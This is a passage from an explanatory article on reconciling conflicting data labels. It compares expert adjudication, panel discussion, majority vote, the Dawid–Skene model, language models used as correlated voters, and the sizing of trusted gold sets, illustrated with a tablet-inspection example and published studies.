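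People trained with an application test also learn any mistakes in its answer key. If the tablet maker's three inspectors overlook hairline cracks when they write the key, they will train the fourth to overlook them too.

### How many teams do this

The Google Health interviews and the Thomson Reuters appendix describe much the same routine, although one concerns medical images and the other mainly legal and professional text. In both, the teams have people label independently before any discussion, and they use disagreements to improve the guideline. The Google Health teams put most of their effort into preparation and mostly made spot checks once full labelling had begun, whereas the Thomson Reuters team adds a second round of reconciliation after full labelling, in which only the disputed cases go back to the experts.

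This similarity is some evidence that the steps are useful, but neither source compares a project that followed the routine with one that didn't. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) notes that few researchers have measured exactly how much such steps improve quality or save time.

Klie and colleagues also surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labelled or checked the data. The papers rarely mentioned training for labellers, a pilot study or repeated rounds, and those that described how they turned conflicting answers into one label mostly used majority vote. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as good or excellent in most papers and subpar in 30%. The survey found that reporting was generally poor, so some teams may have run pilots without mentioning them. It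 also covers only research on text. A hospital or a factory has more at stake in its labels than a research group, but it may also have less experience of labelling.

### Three ways to adjudicate

Even a good guideline leaves disputes, and the cheapest way to settle them is to have one more expert decide. This is the plan in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), which tests how AI agents react to false accusations. Two experts label each case separately and quote the evidence for their labels. Where they differ, a third sees the original material and both sets of reasons, then decides. The team keeps the two independent labels and a record of the decision, so that anyone can later check how often the third expert sided with each of the first two. However, the result depends on one person's judgement of the cases that people judge least consistently. The breast pathologists, for instance,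 repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only about half the time.

In a panel, the experts discuss each disputed case until they agree. This is the most thorough method because they can point things out to one another, but several expensive people have to spend time on the same case. In a third method, labellers read one another's reasons and then label the case again on their own. They don't have to meet or win an argument in front of colleagues, but some cases remain in dispute. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) mentions a 2019 study by Schaekermann and others in which experts identifying Parkinson's disease disagreed on more than half of the cases, and a structured exchange of this general kind did not completely remove the disagreement.

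Krause and colleagues' study has the best numbers on what a panel adds. The three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on. The table shows how many cases each set of earlier grades had caught, out of those the panel finally called moderate or worse.

| Grades before discussion | Moderate or worse cases caught |
|---|---|
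| Retina specialist A | 74.6% |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% |
| Retina specialist C | 82.1% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

After discussion, the panel graded 210 cases as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the same three people would have missed 25 of them, grading 22 of those as no disease. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, making it more severe on 97 and milder on 16. This pattern fits the idea that one specialist often notices a small lesion the other two have overlooked and can then show it to them, whereas a vote would discard that specialist's answer.

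Discussion also revealed that some specialists had been counting fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two optic-disc widths of the centre of the retina, while the protocol for those photographs set the limit at one. The panel settled on one width and reassessed the affected photographs. It had applied a limit of two to a separate set of photographs, which the team used to tune its model. A panel can be consistent within each batch but apply different rules across batches, which is a good reason to write its decisions into the guideline.

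The study does not show that the panel was right. The table compares the specialists' earlier grades with a standard they helped to create, and no independent examination of the patients' eyes checked that standard. The specialists also said that they had graded more precisely than doctors do in everyday practice, so a model trained to match the panel may flag disease that an ordinary clinic would miss. Adjudication also takes a lot of specialists' time. The team had about 1.67 million photographs for developing its model and adjudicated only 3,737 of them.

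Whichever method a team chooses, it usually adjudicates only the cases on which people disagreed. In the earlier example, inspectors A and B dispute 30 of 200 photographs and both accept 20 others that show a hairline crack. Even if a senior inspector settles all 30 disputes correctly, those 20 photographs stay mislabelled, so 10% of the final labels are wrong. The company would find this out only by mixing some undisputed photographs in with the disputed ones it sends to the senior inspector, without saying which are which.

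### Anchoring, rank and the wish to agree

A discussion can settle a case for bad reasons. People tend to adjust their judgement towards the first answer they hear, an effect called anchoring, and they may defer to a senior colleague even when they disagree. Both would make a panel look more united than it is.

The sleep technologists in Schaekermann and colleagues' study discussed 30 disputed stretches of sleep and reached a unanimous decision on every one. They had no time limit and could declare a stretch impossible to resolve, but never did. Their final decisions only partly matched a majority vote, with a kappa of 0.54. The kappa between the final decisions and each technologist's original labels was 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02.

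One of the three technologists gave answers that matched the outcome no better than chance. That technologist may have misread these 30 stretches and accepted correction, or may have been right on some of them and given in; the figures would be the same in either case. No single technologist won every argument, because even the best match was well short of 1. The figures are rough, since they come from 30 stretches that the researchers chose because the technologists disagreed.

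Schaekermann and colleagues review earlier research that gives mixed evidence on group discussion. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and found that averaging the answers of groups that had talked was substantially more accurate than averaging the answers of individuals. This evidence is valuable because the true answers were known. Nemeth (1977) found that jurors who had to reach a unanimous decision changed their minds more often and were more confident in the verdict, so confidence after a discussion may come partly from the requirement to agree. In a hiring exercise by Liu and colleagues (2018), some people said they had changed their opinion because they were convinced, and others said they had done so to appease the group.

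None of these studies varied the rank of the people in the room, so the size of that effect on labels is unknown. The precautions are still worth taking because they require little effort. The tablet maker can collect every label before the meeting, hide who gave which, and ask the most junior inspector to speak first. It can also allow "no decision" as an outcome. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a neutral expert in advance to break deadlocks, because otherwise the person who argues longest may win. Time limits are risky. Kiesler and Sproull (1992), also in Schaekermann and colleagues' review, found that people under a limit exchanged fewer arguments and became more polarised.

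### Do adjudicators agree with each other?

If adjudication finds the truth, two adjudicators working separately should usually reach the same decision. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this on chatbots' answers to medical questions, which labellers had checked for factual errors. The first labellers were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. They disagreed 23% of the time on 1,741 short sections with at least two labels each, and unanimously found an error in only six of them.

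Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5, a language model, look for errors too. They sent 834 sections to adjudication, nearly all because the labellers had disagreed with one another or with the model. Medical experts judged these sections from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers judged them separately by looking for published evidence. Some sections were judged by two medical experts or two fact-checkers.

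| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections judged twice | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The experts agreed 81% of the time, but their alpha was 0.05, barely better than chance. Part of this gap arises because the experts found errors nearly everywhere, which made "no error" a rare label, but the rest reflects real disagreement. At least one expert cleared 24 of the sections, and both cleared only two of those, so one expert's verdict of "no error" was almost useless for predicting another's. The fact-checkers did somewhat better, with both clearing 19 of the 85 sections that at least one had cleared.

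This is a severe test because the adjudicators saw only sections that were already in some doubt, and nobody knows how well the same people would agree on a random sample. Cecil and Freedman recruited them through an online platform and relied on its certificates of expertise. The adjudicators also worked alone, so the result is evidence against having one further expert decide, but it is little evidence about panels. Even so, an organisation that sends each dispute to one expert and records the answer as truth would never notice a problem of this size. It could check by sending perhaps 50 disputes to a second expert.

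The first labels were not a safe alternative, because an individual first labeller caught only 21% of the errors when measured against labels that included the medical experts' decisions. Only 2% of GPT-5's error reports were correct when judged against the sections on which all the first labellers agreed, but 90% were correct when judged against the labels that included the experts' decisions.

The 90% figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the experts read its comments before giving their final answer, and some then reported an error where they had first seen none. A persuasive comment can change an expert's answer even when the comment is wrong. However, the experts had already reported a major error in 35% of their judgements before reading any comments, so the comments do not account for all the errors they reported. Adjudication improved the labels here by uncovering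 serious mistakes that the first labellers had missed, but its individual decisions were not very repeatable, so the adjudicated labels may still be wrong.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers conclude that teams should stop forcing every case into one label. Cabitza and colleagues call this view perspectivism and describe a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, a team collects many people's judgements but still reduces them to a single label, by a vote or a discussion. In the strong version, it keeps all the labels and uses them to train and test the model. The simplest method is to enter a case in the training data once for each label it received. If two inspectors call a specked tablet a defect and one accepts it, the photograph goes in twice as "defect" and once as "accept", which trains the model to treat such tablets as doubtful.

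Cabitza and colleagues argue that disagreement is often informative. A case may be ambiguous or fit two categories at once, and on hard cases a majority vote may overrule the few people who understand them. Cabitza and colleagues also cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none matched the majority on more than 89% of them. They conclude that the majority label represented few of the people who produced it. This example seems weak, because if each radiologist made a few unrelated mistakes, all 13 would sometimes differ from the majority, and the majority would be more accurate than any of them.

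The practical evidence is better. Guan and colleagues (2018), cited by Schaekermann and colleagues, trained separate models to imitate individual eye doctors and then combined the predictions. When tested on the labels from Krause and colleagues' panel, this method could work better than one model trained on majority labels. Keeping the doctors' differences during training helped to predict labels that a panel had agreed on, so a team can accept this part of the case and still believe there is a right answer.

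Röttger and colleagues reply that the choice depends on what the model is for. A researcher studying how opinions on hate speech differ should collect those opinions without altering them. A social media company enforcing its own policy needs labels that follow the policy, even though reasonable people would have written a different one. A detailed guideline also lets outsiders read the rule and object to it. Röttger and colleagues advise against leaving the choice unstated, because the labels then neither represent people's views properly nor follow one rule.

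Written rules never cover every case, so labellers fill the gaps with their own judgement. Whoever writes the rules may also ignore the views of a minority. A team that instead wants a fair picture of people's opinions needs dozens or hundreds of labellers for each case. One project that Röttger and colleagues mention collected judgements from 641 people but could cover only 15 examples. A team that welcomes different answers also cannot easily tell a sincere opinion from a careless mistake, and a low kappa is no longer a sign of poor work.

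The tablet maker needs one rule, because each tablet either ships or doesn't, and three inspectors are too few to represent patients' opinions. It is less clear whether experts making a diagnosis should always settle on one label. The sleep technologists' disagreement did not reflect different values, but if the brain was passing from one stage to another during those 30 seconds, neither stage was quite right. In that case, the original two-to-one split may describe the sleeper better than the unanimous decision that followed.

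## Combining labels by vote or statistical model

Calculating the final label from existing labels is cheaper than adjudication. The company can count votes or use a statistical model that estimates how reliable each labeller is.

### When a majority vote works

If three inspectors each label 90% of photographs correctly and make their mistakes independently, all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of photographs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. A majority vote is therefore right on 97.2%, which reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

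The vote helps much less if the inspectors share some mistakes. Suppose 5% of the photographs show a kind of hairline crack that all three inspectors mislabel. If each inspector is still wrong on 10% of photographs overall, each makes independent mistakes on about 5.3% of the others. The majority is then wrong on the whole 5%, plus another 0.8% of all photographs where at least two inspectors make independent mistakes. Its error rate is 5.8%, twice as high as before, although each inspector is just as accurate. Adding inspectors who mislabel the same cracks could reduce only the 0.8%.

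The benefit also depends on how accurate the labellers are. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) gives the general formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among independent labellers. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. If each is right 90% of the time, adding more than three labellers improves accuracy only slightly.

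A majority vote can be less accurate than the best labeller alone. If three inspectors are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 90.2% of the time, about the same as the best inspector. If they are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the vote is right only 91% of the time, below the best inspector's 95%.

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that no other method can beat a majority vote when labellers are independent and equally accurate on both labels, and each label is more common than the labellers' error rate. If the inspectors are wrong 10% of the time, this covers any batch in which between 10% and 90% of the tablets are defective. If only 5% are defective, a photograph with two votes for "defect" and one for "accept" has a 68% chance of showing a good tablet, because good tablets are so much more common.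 Labelling such photographs "accept" would therefore produce fewer wrong labels. A drug manufacturer might still prefer to follow the majority, since shipping a bad tablet is worse than discarding a good one.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives careless and careful labellers the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each labeller's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They applied their model to patient histories recorded by doctors, according to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language.

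With two labels, the model has two numbers for each inspector. Sensitivity is the share of defective tablets the inspector labels "defect", and specificity is the share of good tablets the inspector labels "accept". With more labels, the model has a table for each labeller showing how often they give each answer for each true label.

If the company knew the true labels, it could count each inspector's mistakes. If it knew how often each inspector made mistakes, it could work out the most likely label for each photograph. It knows neither, so the procedure starts with a guess and alternates:

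1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for every photograph.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate the share of defects and each inspector's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each photograph shows a defect.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting a photograph with a probability of 0.77 as 0.77 of a defect and 0.23 of a good tablet.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

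Imagine a new batch of 1,000 photographs for which the procedure has settled on a 20% share of defects and these rates:

| Inspector | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.99 |

In one photograph, A and B accept the tablet and C calls it a defect. For each possible truth, the model multiplies how common it is by the probability that each inspector would then have given the label they gave:

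- defective: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.0168
- good: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0051

The probability of a defect is 0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.0051) = 0.77, so the model labels the item defective even though the majority accepted it. A and B miss defects so often that their acceptance is weak evidence, and C rarely raises a false alarm.

The next table shows how many of the 1,000 photographs would have each combination of labels if the rates were exactly right.

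| Who says "defect" | Photographs | Majority vote | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 59 | Defect | 0.99 |
| A and B | 57 | Defect | 0.44 |
| A and C | 40 | Defect | 0.97 |
| B and C | 26 | Defect | 0.95 |
| Only A | 144 | Accept | 0.12 |
| Only B | 138 | Accept | 0.08 |
| Only C | 22 | Accept | 0.77 |
| Nobody | 514 | Accept | 0.01 |

The model converges slowly, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Starting from the majority vote, it gives the photographs that only C rejected a probability of 0.21 in the first round and 0.30 in the second.

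The final labels are wrong for 6.8% of the photographs, compared with 8.6% for the majority vote. They are identical to C's labels, so the company could have used those, but it could not have learned from a count of votes that C was the inspector to follow. The company can also use the probabilities to choose which photographs to check again. The 57 that only A and B rejected are the obvious candidates, because their probabilities are close to 50%.

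### Few labels and shared errors

Whether the model follows C's label when only C rejects a tablet depends on C's false-alarm rate, which is 1% in the example. If that rate were above 3.3%, the model would accept those tablets. In a set of 200 photographs with 160 good tablets, the difference between 1% and 3.3% is about four photographs, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

With only two inspectors, the model has no single solution. Their labels can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the share of defects and two error rates for each inspector). Three inspectors give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which leaves none for checking the model's assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from only two labellers, both language models, so it needed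 extra information and used 400 examples labelled by people to set the starting values for the error rates.

The model also has no independent standard of correctness. It estimates each labeller's accuracy from their agreement with the others, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as "a popularity contest for labels". The tablet maker's original 200 photographs are an extreme case. Inspector C agreed with A and B wherever they agreed and had the deciding vote on the other 30 photographs, so C matched the majority every time. The procedure would estimate C's error rate as zero in the first round and then stop, giving every label a probability of 100%. If all three inspectors overlooked a hairline crack in 20 of the accepted tablets, those 20 wrong labels would also have a probability of 100%.

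This approach assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one labeller's answer gives no information about another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) includes this assumption in the model. When labellers make the same mistake, the model counts each repetition as separate evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three labellers in which assuming independence leads to the wrong decision, even when the calculation uses each labeller's true error rates.

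Medical statisticians use the same kind of model to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests, by a median of 9 percentage points. The equivalent in the factory would be two inspectors who trained together and look more reliable than they are because they miss the same defects.

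Standard checks of the model's fit did little to show which tests shared errors. One popular check identified the right pair only 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 65% of the time. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual models that allow for shared errors as difficult to implement. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains a simpler extension called GLAD, which gives each case its own difficulty. That should help with blurred photographs, where everyone is more likely to go wrong, but not with a crack that every inspector confidently ignores.

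### Does the model beat the vote in practice?

Whether a statistical model beats majority vote depends largely on whether the labels fit the model's assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven independent votes per product. Dawid–Skene recovered the right label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when no labeller deliberately gave wrong answers. The simulation favoured Dawid–Skene because the labellers were independent, as the model assumes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) chose majority vote, citing earlier studies in which majority vote did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate labellers.

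Neither majority vote nor the Dawid–Skene model gives a reliable estimate of how likely its labels are to be correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of several methods with their accuracy on 39 datasets labelled by people. Majority vote was underconfident and Dawid–Skene was overconfident.

Vote shares can understate the chance that a label is right. If two of three inspectors say "defect", the vote share is 67%. But if the inspectors are independent and right 90% of the time, and half the tablets are defective, the label has a 90% chance of being right. Dawid–Skene is probably overconfident at least partly because it treats shared errors as separate evidence. A company that sends every label below 80% confidence to a senior inspector would therefore review too many photographs if it used vote shares and too few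 if it used Dawid–Skene.

### Another label or another photograph

An organisation can spend money on a second label for one photograph or a first label for a new one. Ipeirotis and colleagues studied this choice in an extension of *Get Another Label?*, a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis. They simulated labellers on eight standard datasets by flipping the correct labels at random, and trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions.

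On a dataset of mushrooms, relabelling the same 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones when the labellers were right only 60% of the time. With 50 examples and labellers who were right 80% of the time, labelling new examples worked better. Repeated labelling soon made the labels for those 50 examples almost perfect, but 50 examples were not enough to learn from.

Costs can change the answer. A photograph may be much more expensive than a label if someone has to find a rare defect and set up the camera. Let r be the cost of obtaining a photograph divided by the cost of one label, so a photograph with k labels costs r + k. For the price of the tablet maker's 200 photographs with three labels each, it could have had:

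| Cost of a photograph, in labels | Photographs with one label each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 4 | 280 |
| 10 | 236 |

The factor of 1/(1 − 2e) from learning theory applies when a model is tested on new labels with the same share e of random mistakes, which hide part of the model's error. When the model is tested on the true labels instead, random mistakes in the training set multiply the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2e)². So 200 photographs with 2.8% wrong labels are worth about 178 with correct ones, and 280 photographs with 10% wrong labels are worth about 179. For independent inspectors who are right 90% of the time, labelling everything three times would therefore break even when a photograph costs about four times as much as a label. In Khan and Misri's experiment, which tested models on the original labels, 20% random mistakes reduced the value of the training set by a factor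 of about 2.6, close to the predicted 2.8. Mistakes that inspectors share make repeat labelling less worthwhile, because further labels do not remove them.

Relabelling selected cases is usually better than relabelling all of them. In another experiment with labellers who were right 60% of the time, Ipeirotis and colleagues gave every example three labels, then compared ways of choosing which examples to label again. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, models scored 0.770 on average when the examples were taken in turn. They scored about 0.825 when the examples chosen were those that were most uncertain based on both their existing labels and a trained model.

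Relabelling the examples with the most divided labels gave worse labels in the long run than relabelling all the examples in turn. It spent most of the effort on a few examples and never returned to those that had started with unanimous wrong labels. With labellers this poor, three matching labels are wrong 23% of the time when the two answers are equally common. A trained model can flag such cases if, based on similar examples, it gives the unanimous label a low probability.

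The tablet maker can use these results only as a rough guide. The simulated labellers made mistakes independently of one another and of how hard each example was, whereas Ipeirotis and colleagues expect real labellers' errors to be correlated.

### Using a model's prediction, or every label

A trained model's predictions can also help decide the final label. Suppose two inspectors disagree about a speck, but inspectors have called almost every similar speck a defect. A model trained on the other photographs will predict "defect", which adds information missing from the two conflicting labels. *CROWDLAB* (2022) combines labellers' votes with a model's predictions. It also describes a simpler alternative, in which the model counts as one more labeller in Dawid–Skene. But the model learned from the inspectors' labels. If they all label hairline cracks as acceptable, the model will too, and Dawid–Skene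 will treat its prediction as independent confirmation.

Another option is to train on every label, as in the strong version of perspectivism. Ipeirotis and colleagues simulated five labels per example from labellers who were right 60% of the time, and training on all five beat majority vote on all eight datasets. A three-to-two vote among such labellers is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, and keeping all five labels preserves that uncertainty in the training data. The advantage disappeared when the labellers were right 80% of the time, and also when the researchers relabelled only selected examples. In the latter case, training on every label did markedly worse on one dataset.

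With either method, an organisation still needs a single answer for each item in the test set, or at least a rule for scoring a model on items where the labellers disagree.

### Eleven intensive-care consultants

These experiments mostly used simulated labellers or crowd workers. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested majority vote on senior doctors' labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently rated 60 patient records on a scale from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained only the doses of two drugs, the oxygen supplied, blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate. Agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383.

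The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They tested the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. A prediction counted as correct only if the model gave an A to a patient about to leave or an E to one about to die. The 11 models often gave the same patient different ratings, and the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.255.

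A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254. F1 normally balances missed cases against false alarms, but the version used here equals the share of correct predictions because each record gets one prediction.

Sylolypavan and colleagues then tried leaving out the consultants whose labels were hardest for a model to learn. They trained a model on four-fifths of each consultant's labels and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every record had been used for testing. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 reached 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost all the individual consultants' models. The researchers argue that labels are hard to learn when an expert applies rules inconsistently, so a team should check how learnable each expert's labels are before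 taking a vote.

The improvement is large, but both models are poor. Always answering A would have scored 0.50, because half the patients were about to leave. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models performed badly and mention the small training set, uneven use of the five grades and differences between hospitals as possible reasons.

The scoring may also have favoured the smaller vote. It counted B, C and D as wrong for every patient, and the consultants seldom used the extreme grades. One of the more learnable consultants gave an E to six of the 60 records, and another gave it to only one. A vote among 11 people can easily eliminate a grade that few of them use, even if those few are right.

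A further test supports this suspicion. The researchers averaged each model's predictions over a patient's last five hours and tried a more lenient scoring rule, under which middling averages could count as correct for patients who later left. The smaller vote was then only slightly better than the full one. The correlation between a consultant's learnability and their model's performance in Bern was 0.51 in the main test but −0.51 under this rule, meaning that the more learnable consultants now tended to produce worse models.

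Learnability is a doubtful measure of quality because a model can perfectly learn the labels of an inspector who accepts every tablet without looking, while a small model may be unable to reproduce those of an inspector who notices subtle cracks. Throwing out the second inspector's labels would remove the only record of those cracks. With only sixty records, a score of 0.7 also has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could easily put a consultant on the wrong side of the cut-off. The study is a good reason to test a majority vote against outside results before relying on it, but the case for choosing experts by learnability is weak.

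### Language models as extra voters

Language models can now add a label at very little cost. For *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), two people and a language model independently recorded whether job advertisements asked for particular skills, and the majority label was final. Although the three votes count equally, the language model is in effect the adjudicator, because with yes-or-no labels its vote affects the result only when the two people disagree.

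*AI-CROWD* uses the majority vote of 11 language models in place of reference labels when none exist. This vote is reliable only to the extent that the models are independent, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that such models share training data and have similar designs.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for the company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared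 with 90.5% for the best single model.

The cost of shared errors can be expressed as an effective number of voters:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

Here n is the number of voters and c is the average correlation between their errors. The voters are equivalent to n independent voters if c is 0, and to only one if c is 1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit on accuracy, showing that when errors are correlated, adding more models does not bring the vote's error rate down to zero.

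In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid–Skene did not fix this problem, and was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly fewer than the 72.0% for majority vote.

Kohli estimates that ten people would have been equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters on the same kinds of task. That comparison is rough because the reference labels were the majority votes of 100 people, and the estimate treats those people as interchangeable. For ambiguous sentences, a model's "error" may also be a reasonable minority view.

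Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are at least as closely related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. The table shows results for the same 400 pairs. The small models are free to download, and the six leading models are the three listed plus three versions of Google's Gemini.

| Voters | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
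|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent voters, yet their vote was the most accurate, at 93.3%. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones made the group more independent and raised the accuracy of its vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. Part of that rise may come from having an odd number of voters, because the researchers counted ties as wrong. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best. An organisation therefore needs to consider both accuracy and independence when choosing its voters.

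These experiments all used text, so language models that look at tablets might share more or fewer errors. It is also unclear how often a language model makes the same mistakes as the people it votes with. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) assumes, without establishing, that ambiguous tasks lead people and models to make the same errors. If the tablet maker's guideline does not define specks, a model that reads it may well interpret the term as the inspectors do.

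Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the voters' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, then using the same set to choose the voting method. The tablet maker could test its inspectors and any language model this way, provided it has some photographs whose labels do not depend on the people and models it is testing.

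## Building and using a trusted subset

A trusted subset, also called a gold set, can supply such photographs. Suppose the tablet maker has collected 10,000 photographs with one label each. It doesn't have the resources to recheck them all, so it relabels a few hundred as carefully as it can and uses them to judge the rest.

### Random cases and hard cases

The company needs a random sample of photographs to estimate how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Hard cases, such as faint specks and short scratches, are better for finding where its rules fail, but they cannot give the overall error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the photographs are borderline, and the inspectors mislabel 40% of them and 2% of the other 9,000. That makes 580 wrong labels, or 5.8%, but a check of borderline photographs alone would give an error rate of 40%. A set of hard cases also contains only the difficulties that somebody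 has already noticed. If everyone overlooks hairline cracks, nobody will add them to the set, but a random sample may include some by chance.

The company can also sample each label separately. This gives a better estimate for the rare label. If 1,000 photographs are labelled "defect" and 9,000 "accept", a plain random sample of 200 would include only about 20 "defect" labels. The company might instead check 100 of each and find 20 wrong "defect" labels and 2 wrong "accept" labels. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight the results by how common each label is: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. Counting 22 errors in 200 checks would wrongly give 11%.

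### How many labels to check

If a share p of the labels is wrong and the company checks n of them at random, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Labels checked | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 2.9 |
| 864 | 2.0 |
| 3,457 | 1.0 |

With 200 checks, the company would know only that the rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks, though small collections need fewer. If the company had only 1,000 labels in total, 464 checks would give a margin of 2 percentage points.

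The formula doesn't work when the checkers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the error rate that would leave a 5% chance of drawing no errors. For 50 labels, solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives p = 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of labels checked gives nearly the same answer. The error rate could therefore still be about 6% after 50 labels without an error, and it takes about 300 error-free labels to show that the rate is below 1%.

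None of this accounts for the checkers' own mistakes. Suppose they wrongly overturn 2% of correct labels and catch 80% of wrong ones. If only 1% of the labels are actually wrong, the checkers will report an error rate of about 2.8% (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 80%), and most of the labels they report as wrong will be correct.

### Who supplies the trusted labels

The three inspectors are a poor choice, because any mistake they share would become part of the standard. Examining the tablet itself under magnification or sending it to the laboratory is better, but the company can do this only if it has kept the tablets it photographed. The photograph also may not show everything the laboratory finds. If a crack is on the underside, "defect" is the correct label for the tablet, but no model could detect the crack from the photograph.

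Where no such measurement exists, people who took no part in the original work can check the labels. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models make decisions that suit a given character. Three outside experts answered 176 of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the official answers. All three chose the official answer to 157 questions, and two of the three chose it for the other 19. A fourth expert then compared those 19 official answers with the alternatives and approved them all. This approval is weaker evidence, because accepting an answer is easier than reaching it independently. The tablet maker could copy the first stage, with the old labels hidden from the experts.

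### Cases that nobody can settle

The checkers will also be unable to label some photographs. Dropping these from the test would make it less representative, because the camera will keep photographing specked tablets.

Suppose 15% of the photographs are disputed, and later laboratory tests show that a model is right on 98% of the clear ones and 65% of the disputed ones. If the test set excludes the disputed photographs, the model scores 98%. On the production line, it is right 0.85 × 98% + 0.15 × 65% ≈ 93% of the time, so its error rate is about 7%, more than three times the 2% measured on the test set.

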